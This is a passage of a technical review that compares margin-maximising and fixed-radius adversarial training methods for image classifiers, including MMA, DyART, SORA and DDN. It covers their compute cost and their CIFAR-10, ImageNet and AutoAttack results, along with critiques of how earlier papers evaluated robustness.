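Other methods keep one radius and change each example's weight. GAIRAT gives more weight to examples whose label flips after few attack steps, and MAIL gives more to those with a small logit gap under attack. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, GAIRAT reached 38.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 53.2% for plain fixed-radius training. MAIL combined with TRADES, a variant that trains for similar predictions on clean and attacked images, reached 50.1%, compared with 54.3% for TRADES alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the use of attack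 steps and logit gaps as poor substitutes for the margin. That is plausible, since an example with a small gap can have a large margin, but the results could also mean that extra weight on the hardest examples does not help.

### When one margin grows at another's expense

The analysis of lower and upper bounds concerns one example, but a training step uses a whole batch. A second example of the same class, at (−1, 2), has a gap of 5 and a margin of 1 under the linear classifier. The gradient of its margin is (−0.32, 0.24), which points opposite to the first example's (0.16, −0.12), so the step that raises the first margin from 2 to 2.081 lowers the second from 1 to 0.818. Raising the bias would increase both margins, but it would move the boundary closer to the examples of the other class.

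Xu and colleagues call this "conflicting dynamics" and measured how common it is. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an example as the rate at which the example's margin changes during an update. They applied one update of fixed-radius training at 8/255 to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one adversarially. Among the correctly classified images in the batch with margins below 8/255, the speed was negative for 28.8% in the normally trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one, meaning that the update reduced these images' margins even though it was computed on them.

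These percentages cover only images for which the search found a good boundary point, about 85% of the correctly classified ones. They also describe a single update, so we can't tell from them whether the same images lose out repeatedly or different images do at different updates.

DyART reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Xu and colleagues ran one DyART update on the normally trained network, using the same batch. Among images with margins below 4/255, 15.3% had a negative speed, compared with 29.2% for fixed-radius training. They attribute this to the shrinkage function, which gives small margins more weight, so an update that reduces them is less likely to lower the total loss.

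DyART's ablation suggests that favouring small margins accounts for little of its robustness. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a network trained with $\alpha = 8$, which favours small margins, reached 50.03% accuracy (standard deviation 0.16). With $\alpha = 0$, which weights all margins below the cutoff equally, it reached 49.65% (standard deviation 0.18). Accuracy on unaltered images rose more clearly, from 83.9% with $\alpha = 8$ to 85.6% with $\alpha = 0$. Where DyART takes its gradient may matter more than how it weights the examples, though no experiment separates the two.

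### Training on minimal perturbations without penalising their norm

A simpler procedure trains the network on inputs produced by a minimum-norm attack, using the ordinary classification loss with no norm term. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with DeepFool in 2015, and Rony and colleagues in 2018 with DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), an l2 attack that adjusts the perturbation's direction separately from its length.

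This also enlarges margins, for the same reason as MMA training does. Training on exact minimal perturbations maximises margins with a different weight for each example, and Ding and colleagues describe DDN training as a special case of MMA training.

DDN training and MMA training treat examples far from the decision boundary differently. Cross-entropy at the boundary has the same factor of one half whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away, so without a limit on the perturbation's norm, very robust examples keep taking part in training, as they do with a linear shrinkage function. DDN training sets such a limit. For an example whose boundary is farther away than the limit, the training input falls short of the boundary, where cross-entropy is small, so the example receives something close to fixed-radius training. MMA training drops such examples. If DDN finds no adversarial example, it returns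 the unaltered image for training, whereas MMA training treats the margin as very large and ignores the example.

Ding and colleagues downloaded the DDN-trained networks and found them very similar to MMA networks trained with a fairly low limit. In the same l2 tests on CIFAR-10, fixed-radius networks had to give up much more accuracy on unaltered images to reach a high average accuracy under attacks of several sizes. The DDN network for CIFAR-10 was a larger version of the architecture Ding and colleagues used for their own training, so the comparison may make DDN training look better than it is.

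Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained with SuperDeepFool and claimed state-of-the-art robustness to minimal l2 perturbations. Neither method has l-infinity results that can be compared with the usual fixed-radius networks at 8/255.

### Passes per update

Fixed-radius training with $k$ PGD steps takes $2k + 2$ passes per update. The table compares this with the margin methods for one correctly classified CIFAR-10 image.

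| Method | Passes | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | no |
| Stop-gradient loss, one competing class | 3 | no |
| Stop-gradient loss, nine competing classes | 11 | no |
| Fixed radius, 10 PGD steps | 22 | no |
| MMA training | about 35 | no |
| DyART | about 45 | no |
| Unrolled penalty, five steps, leaner version | 72 | yes |
| Unrolled penalty, five steps, released code | 122 | yes |

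For a correctly classified image, MMA training uses 10 PGD steps and then 10 bisection steps, and each bisection step takes only a forward pass. A misclassified image needs no attack and takes two passes, so training requires more computation as the network improves. On MNIST, Ding and colleagues use 40 PGD steps, which raises the count to about 95 passes.

Comparing pass counts overstates the disadvantage of the unrolled penalty. By pass count, PGD with 5 to 13 steps takes 6 to 14 times as long as ordinary training, the same range that Yan and colleagues measured for their penalty. But PGD stores nothing between steps, so unlike the penalty, it doesn't need more memory as the number of steps grows.

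The stop-gradient loss takes the fewest passes of the margin methods, but in the tests by Brooks and colleagues it gave almost no robustness at 8/255. The margin methods that reach useful robustness at that radius take 1.5 to 2 times as many passes as 10-step PGD, partly because their search must locate the boundary accurately, while fixed-radius training only needs an input with high enough loss.

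### Single-step training and its collapse

Fixed-radius training can use as few as one attack step, which takes four passes per update. The usual one-step method, based on FGSM, moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. It often fails suddenly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

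*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and then varied the size of the test perturbation. In the collapsed network, accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The network had lowered its loss at the distances where the perturbed training inputs lay and left errors much closer to the images. The lower bound of Ding and colleagues assumes that training uses the worst input in the ball, but a single step no longer finds that input, so a low loss at the radius implies nothing about the margin.

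SORA keeps the single step but adapts its size. Let $p$ contain the sign of each entry of the loss gradient $g$ at the starting point, and let $g'$ be the loss gradient at the perturbed input. The backward pass for the weight update can supply $g'$ with almost no extra work. The ratio $v = p \cdot g' / \|g\|_1$ compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the loss is quadratic along the step, it reaches its maximum at

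$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the length of the measured step. For example, if the slope has fallen by half, the maximum is twice as far away. Teymourian and colleagues set $\alpha_0$ to 0.02, average $v$ over recent batches and limit $\alpha^*$ to twice the radius. At 8/255, this limit applies whenever $v$ is above about 0.68. The next batch uses the new $\alpha^*$, so the method needs no passes beyond the usual four. Each pixel value moves by a random amount between zero and $\alpha^*$.

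On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest step allowed, so the adaptation made little difference. It mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. The table gives PathMNIST accuracy at 8/255 with an 18-layer residual network.

| Method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| N-FGSM, with more random noise | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% |

In an ablation on the same data, fixing the step size reduced accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.4%, although Teymourian and colleagues present varied perturbations as central to avoiding the collapse.

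SORA approximates multi-step training with less compute, and Teymourian and colleagues treat multi-step training as the upper bound for methods of this kind. SORA uses one step size for the whole batch and adjusts it to the average curvature of the loss, while MMA training adjusts to each image's distance from the decision boundary.

### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026) remove the attack in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. Their method adds a term to the classification loss, as a perturbation-norm penalty does, but the term doesn't measure a distance.

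A ReLU layer changes its input $z$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$. For $z = (3, -4)$, the output is $(3, 0)$ and the change is $(0, 4)$. The method passes this change through all the later layers with their ReLU units left out, which gives a logit-space vector $\phi_\ell$ for each ReLU layer $\ell$. The penalty adds a small multiple of $\phi_\ell$ to the network's logits and applies a cross-entropy loss if this changes or nearly changes the predicted label. The method's name comes from writing each ReLU layer as a Householder reflection, a matrix that differs from the identity by a rank-one matrix. Computing the penalty takes only extra partial forward passes, and an ordinary backward pass then updates the weights.

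The same construction gives directions in the input space that seem relevant to attacks. On a convolutional network for MNIST, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of the test images with perturbations of at most a tenth of the image's l2 norm. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the predicted directions cut the success rate to 9.2%. Doing the same with an equal number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

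Johnson and Rim report that computing the penalty takes as long as 2.8 PGD steps, and that training is 8.7 times faster than with 40-step PGD. The two figures agree if the rest of each update takes about as long as two PGD steps. The trained networks are as robust as those from 3-step PGD training against perturbations with a relative l2 norm of up to 0.02, and as robust as those from 40-step training up to 0.012. Against larger perturbations, the PGD-trained networks are more robust.

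This range is narrow. Their undefended network still classified 88.4% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at a relative norm of 0.075, so it can't have been very vulnerable at 0.02. DeepFool's perturbations on the LeNet of Yan and colleagues had an average relative norm of 0.205, about ten times 0.02. Matching PGD training at such small distances is therefore a weak test, and Johnson and Rim make no claims beyond MNIST.

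The directions in this construction depend on the image and the weights but not on the label. They therefore show where the network's output is sensitive but not where the nearest boundary is, which a margin penalty does take into account. The expansion describes only the linear region around the image, like a single DeepFool step, while PGD can follow the loss into neighbouring regions.

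## Measured robustness and accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested the unrolled penalty with attacks common in 2018, mostly DeepFool. MMA training and DyART also have scores under AutoAttack, a harder test that has been the usual one since 2020. The older results are much more favourable to margin penalties than the newer ones.

### The 2018 experiments

Yan and colleagues (2018) took six trained networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and fine-tuned copies of each with different defences.

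The experiments compared the penalty with Parseval training and two forms of adversarial training. Parseval training keeps each layer's weight matrix close to one that cannot lengthen a vector, which limits how much the layer can amplify a small change in its input. One form of adversarial training used a fixed set of DeepFool examples, and the other used examples from the one-step FGSM attack.

The table leaves out Parseval training and the FGSM variant. The relative DeepFool norm is an average over the test images. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with an l-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

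| Network | Defence | Accuracy, unaltered images | Relative DeepFool norm | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | none | 98.31% | 0.111 | 1.19% |
| | fixed DeepFool set | 98.49% | 0.162 | 4.11% |
| | penalty | 98.65% | 0.225 | 33.18% |
| MNIST, LeNet | none | 99.02% | 0.205 | 26.17% |
| | fixed DeepFool set | 99.18% | 0.263 | 50.67% |
| | penalty | 99.34% | 0.284 | 64.54% |
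| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | none | 79.74% | 0.0259 | 21.34% |
| | fixed DeepFool set | 80.65% | 0.0305 | 27.08% |
| | penalty | 81.70% | 0.0532 | 45.05% |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | none | 89.64% | 0.0420 | 34.41% |
| | fixed DeepFool set | 89.87% | 0.0525 | 45.51% |
| | penalty | 89.96% | 0.0558 | 51.07% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | none | 56.91% | 0.00298 | – |
| | penalty | 57.11% | 0.00454 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | none | 69.64% | 0.00163 | – |
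| | penalty | 69.66% | 0.00243 | – |

The penalty roughly doubled the DeepFool norm on the perceptron and the small convolutional network, and raised it by a third to a half on the other four. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose for all six networks, although ResNet-18 classified only ten more of the 50,000 validation images correctly.

Parseval training hardly changed the norms of DeepFool perturbations on MNIST. With it, LeNet's accuracy under PGD was 23.06%, lower than without any defence. The penalty did better than FGSM training in most cases, though this comparison appears only in plots. Adding a cross-entropy term for FGSM examples to the penalty's objective improved the results further.

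### A column that is always 50%

The main table of the 2018 paper also lists accuracy under FGSM. Every penalised network scores 50.00% in the last column because, for each architecture, Yan and colleagues chose the smallest radius at which FGSM makes the penalised network misclassify half of the images. They then attacked the other versions of that network at the same radius.

The scores of the other versions are real measurements. At the perceptron's radius, the network without a defence classified 3.31% of the images correctly, and the one trained on the fixed DeepFool set classified 22.55% correctly. The "absolute error decrease of 46.69%" that Yan and colleagues report is 50 minus 3.31. The comparison is fair at that radius, but the radius depends on the penalised network, differs between architectures, and is missing from the table.

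The figures in this column can therefore come from very different attacks. The penalised AlexNet classifies only 57.11% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy reaches 50% after falling about seven points. The undefended AlexNet scores 46.05% at the same radius, about four points lower. For the perceptron, accuracy at the chosen radius falls by almost 49 points with the penalty and by 95 without it.

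At half this radius, the table gives an accuracy of 88.93% for both the penalised perceptron and the penalised LeNet. The two networks have different radii, and at a fifth of the radius they score 95.04% and 96.51% respectively. An exact match on 10,000 test images is possible but unlikely, so one of the two figures may be a copying error, though nothing else in the table shows which. If the LeNet figure is wrong, its 14-point lead over training on DeepFool examples at that radius is also in doubt.

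### How hard the attacks were

FGSM often misses adversarial examples that lie within its radius. PGD was the strongest l-infinity attack in the 2018 paper, but Yan and colleagues give only its radius, not the number of steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radii are about a third of the usual 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The undefended networks were suspiciously accurate under this PGD. NIN kept 34.41% accuracy at a radius of 0.01. A change of 0.01 in every pixel value has an l2 norm of about 0.55, and the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues tested misclassified every image at an l2 distance of 0.5. This is only a hint that the PGD was weak, because their network was different and an l-infinity attack is less free to choose its direction than an l2 attack.

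The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack look odd too. It should find shorter perturbations than DeepFool, but on CIFAR-10 it found longer ones for both networks under every defence. For the undefended small convolutional network, its perturbations averaged 0.29, compared with 0.18 for DeepFool. Either the attack stopped too early or the two averages cover different images.

The penalty also increased the average perturbation less under Carlini and Wagner's attack than under DeepFool. The increase was 62% versus 100% on the small convolutional network, and 22% versus 33% on NIN.

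The scale of the pixel values is another difficulty. For the undefended ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the average DeepFool norm is 0.69 and the average relative norm is 0.00163, which implies an input norm of about 423. But a 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, cannot have a norm above 388. The network probably received standardised inputs, which would make every distance about 4.4 times as large as on the 0-to-1 scale.

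The CIFAR-10 figures imply an input norm of about 7. Typical CIFAR-10 images have a norm of about 30 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 14 after subtracting the average colour. If the networks received inputs on a compressed scale, a radius of 0.01 would correspond to more than 2.6/255 in ordinary units, and the accuracy of the undefended networks under PGD would be even harder to believe.

### The baselines of 2018

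The 2018 paper does not compare its method with multi-step adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues had published the year before. Yan and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' PGD only as an attack.

Both forms of adversarial training included as baselines are weak. The DeepFool examples stay fixed while the boundary moves during training, so eventually they no longer show where the network is vulnerable. FGSM training computes new examples at every update, but it can collapse in the way described earlier. Beating these baselines shows that the penalty was a good defence by the standards of 2018, but not how it compares with a strong defence.

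On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues compared the penalty only with no defence, because they could not get the other methods to work well. They found no setting for Parseval training on AlexNet that kept accuracy above 56% and clearly improved robustness. Both forms of adversarial training lowered the accuracy, which was still unsatisfactory after 10 epochs. Yan and colleagues suspected that adversarial training needed more epochs and a better mixture of clean and adversarial examples. They cited a network that other researchers had trained adversarially for about 187 epochs on 50 machines with only a slight loss of accuracy.

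Of the studies discussed below, only those by Xu and colleagues and by Brooks and colleagues ran AutoAttack on margin methods, and neither included the unrolled penalty. Without an AutoAttack score, there is no good estimate of how robust the 2018 networks are. Yan and colleagues released their code and models, so the test would be easy to run.

### Accuracy and DeepFool margins in 2019

In the 2019 follow-up, Yan and colleagues used the MIN rule with the exponential, and they used DeepFool to estimate margins on the test images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. LiuNet is a deeper convolutional network from earlier work on margin losses.

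| Data and network | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Margin without penalty | Margin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 14.93% | 13.87% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 10.39% | 9.87% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, LiuNet | 6.25% | 5.85% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8.20% | 7.62% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.75% | 5.61% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
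| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.23% | 29.94% | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 0.82 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, SENet-50 | 22.37% | 22.19% | 1.19 | 1.92 |

The error fell in every row, and for every network tested on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The largest drop in percentage points was on CIFAR-100, where NIN's error went from 37.75% to 34.49%. On MNIST, the error fell by about half for the perceptron, a third for LeNet and a fifth for LiuNet. The penalty also helped when there was less training data. A perceptron trained with it on 20,000 MNIST images had an error of 1.54%, compared with 1.81% for one trained without it on all 60,000.

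The accuracy gains shrink as the networks get better. Training with the penalty reduces errors by 7% on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, 2% on DenseNet-40 and about 1% on the ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the 0.31-point difference is 155 images out of 50,000. Yan and colleagues report standard deviations only for MNIST, so we can't tell how much the smaller differences would vary between runs.

Some of the gain on ImageNet may come from longer training rather than from the penalty. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the penalised networks for extra epochs, starting again from a fairly high learning rate, but report no run with the same extra epochs and no penalty. The 2018 paper did include such a control on the small datasets.

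The networks whose margins grew most didn't improve most in accuracy, though we'd expect them to if larger margins were the reason for the better accuracy. On SVHN, the margin of ResNet-20 almost tripled, from 0.40 to 1.17, but its error fell by only 0.09 points. On CIFAR-10, the LeNet margin grew by half and the error fell by more than a point. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the networks had different amounts of room to improve, but the margins alone are a poor guide to how much accuracy to expect.

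No other attacks confirm the margins, which have the same problem with units. The undefended ResNet-18 has a margin of 0.70, close to the 0.69 from 2018, so the distances are probably on the standardised scale again. On the 0-to-1 scale, the ResNet-50 margin would then have risen from about 0.18 to 0.39. In the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.31 on an ordinary ImageNet network and 1.36 on an adversarially trained one. If the conversion is right, the penalised ResNet-50 is much closer to the ordinary network than to the adversarially trained one.

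### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make the evaluations of different defences comparable. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail. As Brooks and colleagues describe it, the four are:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size;
- APGD-T, which uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes;
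- a targeted version of FAB, the attack that DyART also uses;
- Square, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and needs only the network's outputs.

AutoAttack combines several attacks, which makes it harder for a network to appear robust through gradient masking. A very flat cross-entropy loss can make APGD-CE fail, but APGD-T uses a loss based on differences between logits, and Square doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack also has few settings to choose, so researchers testing their own defence can't easily weaken it by accident.

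RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

### MMA training against a fixed radius

Ding and colleagues tested MMA training before AutoAttack existed, but their tests were more thorough than most. In the l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, they attacked each image 320 times. Ten of these attacks were PGD runs on the network itself, each from a different random starting point. The others used adversarial examples made for the 31 other networks in the comparison. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The average in the last column covers unaltered images and eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

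| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 30.5% |

MMA training with a limit of 32/255 lost less accuracy on unaltered images than fixed-radius training at 16/255, and it was more robust at large distances than fixed-radius training at 8/255. Its average was also slightly higher than either's. This supports the claim that a separate radius for each image gives a better balance when the size of the attack is unknown. Ding and colleagues also found that a single MMA network did about as well as a vote among several networks trained at different radii.

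At 8/255, MMA led fixed-radius training by only 0.7 points, and TRADES was 5.7 points better than MMA. Ding and colleagues say that TRADES gives up robustness under larger attacks. MMA is ahead from 16/255 upwards, but never by more than two points, and TRADES has the higher average.

The ranking of MMA and fixed-radius training changed when Xu and colleagues tested both with AutoAttack. They used a larger network, WRN-28-10 (a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width), and averaged the weights during training. Their comparison also includes DyART and AWP, a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

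| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 20.40% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, MMA training is less accurate than fixed-radius training in every column, and by more than nine points at 8/255. At that radius, its accuracy is about three points lower than in the tests by Ding and colleagues, while that of fixed-radius training is almost seven points higher, even though the attack was stronger. Better training recipes probably explain much of the rise. Xu and colleagues used weight averaging and stopped training early, before the networks overfitted to the adversarial examples. They did this for all methods, so MMA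 seems to have benefited less. They also ran the competing methods themselves, and a method's inventors might have tuned it better.

### DyART's lead

DyART is the most robust of these methods at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and TRADES is ahead at 12/255 and 16/255. The differences are small. At 8/255, DyART leads TRADES by 0.41 points and fixed-radius training by 1.49, with standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.19. At 2/255, its lead over fixed-radius training is 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Its advantage over TRADES is clearer on unaltered images, where DyART is 2.6 points more accurate.

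On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Xu and colleagues found that DyART was more accurate than the competing methods at every radius and on unaltered images. With a ResNet-18, its accuracy was 18.02% under attack at 8/255 and 49.71% without an attack. Fixed-radius training reached 16.46% and 48.09%. The best competitor at 8/255, a variant called MART that treats misclassified examples differently, reached 17.79% and 45.51%.

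This is the best evidence that a margin penalty can match strong adversarial training. By the earlier count, though, DyART takes about 45 passes per update, while 10-step PGD takes 22. Xu and colleagues trained both for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, so DyART gained one and a half points but used about twice as many passes.

Additional training images affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. With images from a generative model added to the CIFAR-10 training set, DyART's accuracy rose to 93.69% on unaltered images and 63.89% under perturbations of up to 8/255. The second figure is more than nine points higher than without the generated images.

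### Adding DyART's parts one at a time

In the study mentioned earlier, Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the stop-gradient loss of Elsayed and colleagues to find out which parts matter.

All networks were VGG-16s trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the remaining 5,000 for validation. Brooks and colleagues computed the margin only for the strongest competing class. To isolate the effect of the losses, they used neither DyART's weight averaging nor its generated images. They stopped training at the epoch with the best accuracy on 1,024 validation images attacked with 20-step PGD. For each variant, they report two networks, the one with the highest accuracy on unaltered images and the one with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE. The table shows the second, with all attacks at 8/255.

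| Variant | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| + burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| + burn-in, exponential, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| + burn-in, exponential, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| + FAB search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| + FAB search, soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
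| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The best stop-gradient variant has 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE but close to 0% under AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with three other attacks. Those three therefore found adversarial examples for nearly all the images that APGD-CE had missed, which is consistent with gradient masking. DyART has 33.52% accuracy under APGD-CE and loses only 0.28 points under AutoAttack.

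The burn-in period and the exponential made the networks better at resisting APGD-CE but left them with no real robustness at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores don't support Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that both changes greatly improve robustness. A researcher who saw only the APGD-CE results would have picked the wrong method.

This is also a warning about the results from 2018, since Yan and colleagues had only single-loss gradient attacks and DeepFool.

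The settings of the linearised loss may not have been the best ones. For the hinge, Brooks and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 to 25, and 25 worked best, so a larger value might have done better. They tried 1,000 only with the exponential. A larger value seems unlikely to have made the hinge robust to AutoAttack, since 1,000 did not make the exponential robust.

The other DyART network, selected for accuracy on unaltered images, reached 84.89% accuracy without an attack, 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The two networks used the same loss and gradient formula and differed only in their training settings. The accurate margin gradient, which Brooks and colleagues think explains DyART's robustness, therefore isn't enough by itself.

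DyART also did much worse on VGG-16 than in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where it scored 54.69% under AutoAttack. The smaller network and the lack of weight averaging probably explain part of the difference. The settings may also contribute, since Brooks and colleagues copied DyART's λ and α from the original paper. They did not train a VGG-16 with fixed-radius adversarial training, so their study shows which margin losses fail but not whether the one that works is competitive on this network.

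### What this suggests about the unrolled penalty

Ding and colleagues remarked, without giving measurements, that methods based on local linear estimates had not reached strong robustness. The study by Brooks and colleagues supports this for the single-step loss with a stop-gradient.

The unrolled penalty takes several steps and differentiates through the input gradients, so its weight gradient should be closer to the one DyART uses. But DeepFool's path often ends at a boundary point far from the nearest one, and the penalty can reward a function for being flat near the data.

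Accuracy on unaltered images is indirect evidence of robustness. Every VGG-16 that kept more than 83% accuracy on these images had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the networks trained without extra data that were robust at 8/255 all had between 82% and 87% accuracy on unaltered images, whereas ordinary training of a large network gives about 95%. The penalised networks of Yan's group became slightly more accurate than the originals, so if the usual trade-off applies to them, they probably have little robustness at 8/255. They could still be more robust than ordinary networks at much smaller distances, where a defence reduces accuracy less.

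### Comparison with the best published scores

Brooks and colleagues describe DyART as close to the state of the art on RobustBench. This is fair for its results without extra data, but the leading CIFAR-10 entries use very large numbers of generated images.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-28-10, the same architecture as DyART's, on 20 million generated images with the TRADES loss. Their model reached about 67% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and about 92% on unaltered images. DyART used 10 million images from the same source and reached 63.89% and 93.69%. Its accuracy under attack is a little over three points lower, and the smaller training set could explain some of that gap.

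Larger networks have reached higher robust accuracy with adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74%. Unless a stronger attack has since lowered that score, the best results of 2025 and 2026 are at least as high, which is at least ten points above DyART's best. Most of this lead probably comes from larger networks and more data. Nobody seems to have trained a margin method at that scale, and doing so with DyART would take a lot of computation.
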